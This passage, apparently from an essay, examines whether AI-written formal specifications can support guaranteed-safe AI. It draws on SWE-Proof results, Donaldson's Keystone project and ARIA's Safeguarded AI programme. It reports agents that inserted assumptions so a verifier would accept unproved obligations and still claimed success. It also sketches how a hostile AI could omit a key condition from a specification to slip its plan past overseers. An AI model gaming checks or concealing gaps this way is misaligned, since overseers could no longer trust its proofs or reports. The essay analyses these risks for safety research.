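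This result also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft. If most of the agent's failures had been coding errors, verification against its own specification should have caught some of them. Verification made no difference, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the task.

The tests are a weak standard, however, so they could have missed an improvement. AI auditors compared the agent's 425 successful unaided fixes with the programmers' fixes. For 134 of the 425, nearly a third, they found inputs on which the two fixes behaved differently. (The paper gives 26.8%, which is 134 as a share of all 500 problems.) A self-written specification might have prevented some of these hidden errors without changing the test score. The researchers found no improvement when they ran this audit on fixes that agents made after writing their own specifications in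 structured English, but they did not report the same audit for formal specifications.

The results suggest that formality itself is useful. Agents given a correct specification in structured English passed the tests on 97.8% of problems, but only 80.0% also passed the audit. Agents given a correct formal specification passed the tests on 95.1%, and 94.2% also passed verification. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because auditors checked the first and a verifier checked the second.

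### Half a specification

Ma and colleagues had three AI auditors look for five kinds of fault in the specifications that AI wrote alone. On average, 56% of the specifications passed. The table gives the share with each fault, and a specification can have more than one.

| Fault in the specification | Share |
|---|---|
| It leaves out part of the behaviour that the report asks for | 42.5% |
| It rejects correct behaviour | 13.1% |
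| It accepts a faulty version of a function that it describes | 3.9% |
| It excludes inputs that the code should handle | 3.1% |
| It relies on a false statement about existing code | 1.9% |

Almost every failed specification had the first fault in the table, which the paper calls a lack of *faithfulness*. A real fix usually involves several functions. The AI tended to describe some of them correctly and omit the rest, so code with errors in the omitted functions could still pass.

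Suppose the tank's owners ask for a controller that keeps the liquid under 50 degrees and sounds an alarm if the heater fails to switch off. An agent specifies the heater's behaviour correctly but omits the alarm, so a controller with no alarm satisfies the specification. A reviewer who reads the specification line by line finds no mistake, because each line is correct. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to compare the specification with the owners' request.

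Leaving something out of a safety specification is especially bad because the proof becomes easier and everything appears to be in order, as with a world model that is too narrow. A specification that rejects correct behaviour is easier to catch, because the proof fails and somebody investigates.

AI models can also alter a specification that people give them. Fan and colleagues gave several models 303 C functions, with a description of what each should do, and asked them to add the annotations that the verifier VeriFast needs to complete a proof. The formal statements of each function's behaviour kept their intended meaning 92% of the time, and the code kept its meaning 91% of the time. In the other cases, a successful proof might have been about the wrong behaviour or the wrong code.

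Designers can prevent this kind of alteration more easily than an omission, because a simple program can reject any proof that changes an approved formal statement. If the intended behaviour is in English, the program has no such statement to check against. Only 31.4% of the functions passed VeriFast, but the best model in the study was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have far surpassed. Fan and colleagues traced 94% of the errors to poor knowledge of the verifier's rules, a limitation that better training can remove.

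### AI as auditor

If AI proves things faster than people can read specifications, people will want AI to check the specifications too. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) provides some evidence that this could work. It reports that automated measures can judge the quality of specifications as well as experts or better, but it also lists automated measures for validating specifications as an unsolved problem. Both can be true if the measures work well on benchmarks, where somebody already knows the answer, and less well elsewhere.

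The numbers in SWE-Proof give an idea of how useful an AI auditor would be. When agents wrote both a specification and a fix, the auditors judged the specification without seeing the fix or its test results. They failed 92.3% of the specifications that came with an unsuccessful fix, and 50.5% of those that came with a successful one. Out of 500 problems, that works out as follows:

| | Fix passed the tests | Fix failed the tests |
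|---|---|---|
| Specification passed the audit | 210 | 6 |
| Specification failed the audit | 214 | 70 |

When a specification passed the audit, the fix succeeded about 97% of the time, compared with 85% overall. Passing is a useful signal, although some of the difference may arise because hard problems produce both bad specifications and bad fixes. However, requiring a passing audit at the gatekeeper would have blocked half of the successful fixes. The 97% is again based on tests that miss many errors.

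More auditors help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of overlooking a certain omission, and the panel approves a specification if a majority find nothing wrong. With three independent auditors, the omission gets through about 10% of the time, and with nine, about 2%. If the auditors always miss the omission together or catch it together, it gets through 20% of the time, however many auditors there are. If one copy of a model takes the tank's temperature to mean the sensor reading, the other copies probably will too, including the one that wrote the specification.

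Philipp warns that tests carry the same risk, since an agent that writes a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. The SSH program avoided this only because other people had written OpenSSH. AI auditors from different companies may be somewhat more independent than copies of one model, but they are trained on much of the same text. Asking the people who want the software provides a more independent check. Lahiri's paper reports that interactive tools for clarifying a developer's intent improve correctness on benchmark problems, but finding the few questions worth asking is still difficult.

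Agents may also weaken a specification because it is the easiest way to succeed. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove some obligations inserted statements that made the verifier assume them, and reported success. After Philipp banned this, agents marked many parts of the code as outside the proof. He could not ban that outright because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. SWE-Proof automatically rejects the equivalent trick in Lean, a placeholder for a missing proof.

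A checker that can find forbidden statements in a proof still can't detect a requirement missing from the specification. Many of the omissions in SWE-Proof may be innocent, but an agent under pressure to finish a proof has a reason to leave out whatever is hard to prove. A hostile AI would have a stronger reason. It could write a specification that looks thorough, omit the one condition that would block its plan, and supply a valid proof. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of approving specifications, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did for Signal.

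### Where there is no reference answer

Both sides were right that AI would make proofs easier to produce. Dickson was also right that AI would become good at proofs before specifications. AI agents now write millions of lines of valid proof but still omit something important from more than four in ten specifications of ordinary bug fixes. If he meant that AI would help little with specifications, his prediction looks too pessimistic. Without a reference answer to consult, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote acceptable specifications for more than half of the problems, and newer models were already in use by September 2026. Opus 4.8 was commercially available, so specifying ordinary code did not require an AI too dangerous to release.

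These experiments also partly confirm supporters' economic argument. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people write one specification for a whole class of tasks instead of one per task. When AI translates programs from one language to another, the rule that the new version must behave like the old one can serve every program. The OSS-Fuzz project worked similarly. A gatekeeper for a power grid could likewise use one carefully written specification and world model for thousands of plans, which could justify spending years on them, but any omission would then affect every plan.

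There is much less evidence about world models. The models in these projects describe processors and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented. In a reply to Dickson's essay, a supporter pointed out that scientists, including a chemical-physics group, are already writing their basic theories in Lean. This work will be useful, but it formalises theories that scientists already agree on, and a Lean version of thermodynamics could not show that half the tank's water had leaked out.

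All of these projects also had something to compare the AI's work with. SWE-Proof had the programmers' fixes, FrodoKEM had official test answers, and the SSH program had OpenSSH. Anthropic and Theorem's project also produced an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal description of Python's standard interpreter. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so were known edge cases. This is an impressive way to validate a specification, but it is possible only because the standard interpreter exists and can safely run a million programs.

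In SWE-Proof, agents produced acceptable specifications for all 500 problems when they could see the programmer's fix and had to revise until every check succeeded. When they worked from the report alone, they managed 56%. The extra checks explain some of the difference, so exactly how much seeing the fix helped is unknown. A specification of physical or social harm has no such fix to consult, and many of the checks would have nothing to run. For example, a researcher can test an axiom about a Python function on 100,000 inputs in an afternoon, but can't do the same for an assumption about how a city's residents behave in a blackout.

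Some requirements are hard to formalise even in software. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, because engineers can define what a working engine does but have no formula for a good seat. Philipp's agents built a messaging program with verified components, but people still had to judge whether its interface was pleasant to use. Most harms that worry supporters of guaranteed-safe AI depend on how people react, so specifying them is more like specifying a user interface than a database.

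SWE-Proof requires its specifications to reject the faulty code from before the fix, and engineers could apply the same check to physical systems. They could require a proposed specification and world model for aircraft to reject the original design of MCAS, and those for a radar station to reject the system at Thule. This would guard against repeating known accidents, but it could not show whether the AI would have anticipated them. A fairer test would be to give an AI the design documents for a new chemical plant or power station, ask it to list the assumptions most likely to fail, and compare the list with what goes wrong over the following years. Old accidents are less suitable for this test, because AI models have already been trained on the investigators' reports.

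## Specialists' judgements and the record of funded programmes

The experiments with AI-written specifications all had something to check the answers against. For systems with no such check, the evidence is less direct. It consists of what specialists in formal methods expect and what supporters of guaranteed-safe AI did after receiving government funding.

### What 23 specialists can show

In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving, of the American research organisation RAND, published "Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure", for which they surveyed formal-methods specialists, reportedly 23 of them. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they asked whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. The survey therefore concerns the computers and software around an AI rather than what the AI does. A verified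 operating system might stop a thief from copying a model, but its proof would still hold if the model gave dangerous medical advice. Even if the specialists were enthusiastic, we would learn little from their answers about a gatekeeper that needs a model of a city.

A sample of 23 is too small to measure how common an opinion is. If 12 of the 23 hold some view, the 95% confidence interval for all specialists runs from about 33% to 71%, and that assumes the researchers drew names at random. But a small sample is still useful for finding objections. If one specialist in ten knows of a particular obstacle, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 23 does. Surveys like this are therefore more useful for hazard analysis, where a single good objection is worth having, than for settling whether verification will work. The respondents also chose formal methods as a career, which may make them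 optimistic about the field's importance but has taught them what goes wrong.

Others in AI security consider this work worthwhile but not a top priority. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda meant to guide research across the field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its reasons are that AI agents may act in ways people cannot fully monitor, that they may attack the systems they run on, and that AI-written code could make verification much less work. It also promises guarantees that AI systems and their infrastructure will behave "exactly as intended". That wording leaves out the specification gap.

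### A specialist who left and came back

Donaldson (2026) gives a longer and more candid judgement in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. He worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, during which a colleague advised him to change field if he wanted to have any impact. He then moved to fuzzing (testing programs on random inputs) and founded a company that Google bought. He returned to formal methods because of the AI models of late 2025. Although he had no experience of the proof language Lean, he used AI to complete a sizeable proof in it.

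Donaldson separates several obstacles that people usually group together as "scale", and he doesn't expect AI to remove them all. He thinks it will greatly reduce the labour of writing proofs and building tools. He is less sure about fully automatic verifiers, which search through every state a system can reach. Thirty components with ten states each have 10³⁰ combinations, and a language model cannot reduce that number. In guaranteed-safe AI, a large world model also has a great many combinations, so a gatekeeper would have to depend on the AI finding an argument that covers them all at once, as the tank proof does for every time step.

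Making proofs easier to produce could also help indirectly with mistakes in specifications. When the developers of seL4 added one feature to their kernel, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. That much work gives engineers a strong reason to leave a specification alone, even if they have begun to doubt it. Engineers would still have to find the gaps in a specification, but if AI can repair the proofs overnight, they can correct each gap when somebody finds it.

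In "Seven Myths of Formal Methods", Hall argued that the mathematics needed for specification is easy and that any practising engineer should know it. Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than that. Both can be right, because the notation may be simple even when it is hard to decide what to write. Smith's factoring program, for example, needed only multiplication, but its specification was wrong twice.

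He wants people to review specifications carefully and test them, including by fuzzing. But he suspects that constant access to AI will leave fewer people with deep expertise and many more who know just enough to get by. If so, fewer people will be able to audit difficult specifications while the number of specifications grows rapidly.

### An unusually clean specification

Donaldson's new project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models. He chose this software partly because, "unusually for a large software system", it has a clean specification. A language model produces each *token*, a word or piece of a word, by a definite calculation from the model's weights and the previous tokens. Real systems speed this up by processing many users' requests together and storing work that several requests share. Keystone aims to prove that the fast version gives the same result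 as the plain calculation.

This is a good target for a proof, but it also shows how much a clean specification can leave out. Donaldson worries about attacks that stop the service and leaks between customers who share a processor. The plain calculation determines which token comes out, so a proof would prevent one customer's text from appearing in another's answer. But the specification doesn't require that an answer ever arrive, and it doesn't cover timing. If stored work makes a reply faster when someone else has recently sent the same opening words, a customer who times replies can learn something about other people's prompts, even though every token is correct. Handling requests in different groups can also change how the computer rounds numbers, so somebody has to decide which small differences are acceptable.

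Keystone's team can add a property for each of these because they are well-known problems and people have years of experience with similar software. The specification still covers only the calculation, so if the weights encode a model whose outputs deceive its users, a perfectly verified system will compute those outputs correctly.

### The programme that was to build a gatekeeper

Keystone's money comes from Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. The programme is the closest thing to a practical test of guaranteed-safe AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, the first author of the paper that defined the approach.

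The programme began in 2024 with larger ambitions than verified software. Ammann says the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. An early description of what is now Ammann's programme gave its aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

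The plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build the languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A single non-profit would receive £18m to develop the AI that used them. Other teams would then apply the resulting gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full bids for the £18m.

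ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, close to the deadline for bids. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought most of the abilities the £18m was meant to produce would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected all the bids. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple as director, reports that the money went to the tools instead.

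Dalrymple's new candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires and now often send them over the internet. A firewall could protect those connections without anyone having to model the grid itself. ARIA reports that he gave two reasons for this direction. First, AI might change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and information technology gives much faster feedback. Second, AI systems were becoming able to carry out long and complex research on their own, and he wanted a toolkit that would let people oversee that work well. HACMS had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers, and its former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

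He also hoped AI companies would train their models on the programme's tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. This is true only if the specification is fixed. A model that also writes the specification can get the same reward by leaving out whatever is hard to prove.

ARIA next dropped the planned second round of funding for the physical applications, but let the existing projects run to completion. According to Ammann's programme page, these applications were originally meant to demonstrate an alternative to the general-purpose chatbot. A customer would submit a problem and receive a solution with a safety guarantee, but would have no other access to the AI. That reduces risk only if people can't get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, and according to the page, AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available".

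This reason damages the original plan more than most of the critics' arguments do, and it is unrelated to specifications. Even a gatekeeper with a perfect world model would protect nobody from a copy of the AI that runs without a gatekeeper. Ammann adds in the revised plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 had listed guaranteed safety by design as a research priority, but that doesn't oblige any government to require gatekeepers. So the programme now aims at *resilience*, which means making society's systems harder to damage, whoever or whatever attacks them.

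### Getting specifications out of people

The revised plan takes the specification problem more seriously than the programme's change of subject might suggest. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, the trusted base concentrates into "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and these are what people most need to understand and check. She wants tools for several parts of that job:

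- *Elicitation* tools would help people put their goals and assumptions into words, including knowledge that they use without noticing or that is spread among several organisations.
- *Authoring* tools would let people and AI write specifications and world models together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal notation.
- *Auditing* tools would look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people have good reason to trust a specification before anyone relies on it.

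The auditing tools will probably find counterexamples more easily than hidden assumptions, such as the assumption that the tank's sensor won't jam, because finding those takes knowledge from outside the model. An AI that has read thousands of accident reports could well suggest some of these assumptions, which would be useful even with no guarantee that the list was complete.

People who run the equipment are another source of outside knowledge. One of the physical projects, on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 industry professionals before choosing its applications, and built mathematical models of how the chains work. Ammann's programme presents this work as groundwork for products. It is also close to what Bloomfield and Rushby mean by describing the environment, which comes before any requirement.

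Some disagreements about specifications are about values. The programme has funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and the social sciences to work on such questions. Ammann is interested in ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risk, and in bargaining formulas that combine their preferences when they still disagree. If the factory wants its tank to run at up to 50 degrees and the neighbours would prefer 45, a fair procedure can choose the limit. But combining preferences can't reveal whether the sensor sticks. Deliberation helps with R, the requirement, but does little for W, the assumptions about the world, unless the neighbours know something the engineers don't.

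She also suggests a form of specification that compares the AI's plan with doing nothing:

P(harm if the AI acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ

Here δ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. Suppose a storm gives a power grid a 5% chance of a blackout. An absolute limit of 1% would block every plan, even one that reduced the risk to 2%. The comparative rule allows that plan, so it avoids a vacuous guarantee. It also tolerates some errors in the world model, since a mistake that raises both probabilities equally cancels out. But "doing nothing" is hard to define. For an AI that already controls the grid, it might mean leaving the last settings in place, handing over to human operators or switching off, and the three could have very different risks. The rule would also accept a plan that left the 5% risk unchanged when a better one was available.

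Ammann also agrees with the critics that nobody yet knows how to show an outsider that a proof describes the system in front of them.

### Paying someone to break the specification

In May 2026 the programme invited bids for £20m of work on cybersecurity. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which would build and verify security software, and one independent red team to attack what they built. According to Ammann's call for proposals, verified software still needs to be tested by attackers because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the threat may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use.

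The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, a red team attacks for one, and the last week is for studying the results and choosing a new target. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, and ARIA judges them partly on how complete the specification is and how realistic the threats are. One suggested target is the proof-checking software itself, because an AI searching for proofs will also find any flaw that makes the software accept a false proof.

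This is much better than the usual arrangement, in which the people who write a specification decide when it is finished. The attacks may be too short, though. The HACMS red team had six weeks for each of its main attempts, while ARIA's has one week to attack three to five systems at once. ARIA's team can watch the blue teams while they build, and AI will speed up its work, but a week without a successful attack will still be weak evidence that a specification is complete.

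The call also limits itself to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a computer. It argues that these attacks have a limited number of entry points, all of which engineers can in principle describe. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or physically eavesdrop on the hardware. By the call's estimate, pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage comes through routes that these proofs would not cover.

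One of its example targets is software that would manage a private network. The proof would show that only authorised devices can discover and reach the machines they have permission to use, even as devices join, change their keys and lose their access. The example treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input, so the proof does not cover it. If a clerk registers an impostor's laptop, the impostor gets in even though the theorem holds, much as the residents of Easterbrook's care home could open each other's doors.

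There is also some tension over how far the people involved have to trust AI. The call states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a small program can check any proof. Yet Ammann lists how much help the programme can get from AI systems among its open questions, because the answer depends on how reliable and well aligned those systems are. The call's claim is correct for proofs but not for tools that draft specifications and point out hidden assumptions, because an AI could conceal a gap by not mentioning it.

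There were few results to judge at the start of December 2026. The first projects were due to begin on 1 September, so a team that started on time would have finished one cycle in late October. Keystone had its funding, but Ammann's programme still promised to announce the successful teams "in the coming months" and reported no results from the red team. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the mathematics projects as closed and others as active. Together, these projects are meant to produce a single definition, about as long as a dissertation, of the languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

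### Retreat, or a sensible order of work?

A critic can describe this as a retreat. The programme set out to put a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the physical world, and it now funds verified network software. It moved from subjects that are hard to specify, such as clinical trials, to one where people already know most of what a specification should say. In the dispute over scope, critics had complained that supporters cite general AI to show that the approach is important but closed systems to show that it is feasible, and ARIA's money has now gone to closed systems.

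Hatfield-Dodds more bluntly called the approach vaporware, the software industry's word for products that companies announce and never deliver. He said from the start that he liked the idea of AI writing verified software, but he doubted the gatekeeper with a sound and useful model of the physical world. Supporters can now point to delivered proofs, including those of Anthropic and Theorem for 123 software libraries, but nobody has delivered such a gatekeeper.

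Hatfield-Dodds's bet with Goldhaber about the unpickable lock expires at the end of December 2026. At its odds of ten to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of a verified, working lock is about 9%. Goldhaber's later estimate was under 10%, so the two men now barely disagree. A win for Hatfield-Dodds would be fair evidence that supporters underestimate how long physical projects take. It would be poor evidence that such a lock is impossible, because Goldhaber attributed his low estimate to the lack of any project to build one.

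On the more favourable reading, the programme changed the order of its work for good reasons. Dalrymple and Ammann cite faster AI progress, the spread of dangerous models and weaker prospects for agreement, all of which would justify the change even if specifications were easy. Software is also a better place to learn, because a blue team can start correcting a specification within days of a red team breaking it, while an error in the model of a power grid might stay hidden for years. The programme increased its spending on tools for world models, and it still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later subjects.

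The second reading fits the published reasons better, and there is no sign that ARIA tried to specify a physical system and failed. But the critics' main point does not depend on such a failure. ARIA cancelled the second round of physical applications before it began, and that round was the part of the programme most likely to show whether anyone can write a world model that is both sound and useful outside a computer. The programme chose cybersecurity because engineers can list the attacks, so success there would not show whether this is possible for physical systems.

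It should become clearer in 2027 whether the physical work has been postponed or abandoned. Ammann has not ruled out another call for applications that year, but the programme ends in December 2027, so any team funded then would have only months to model a grid or a hospital.
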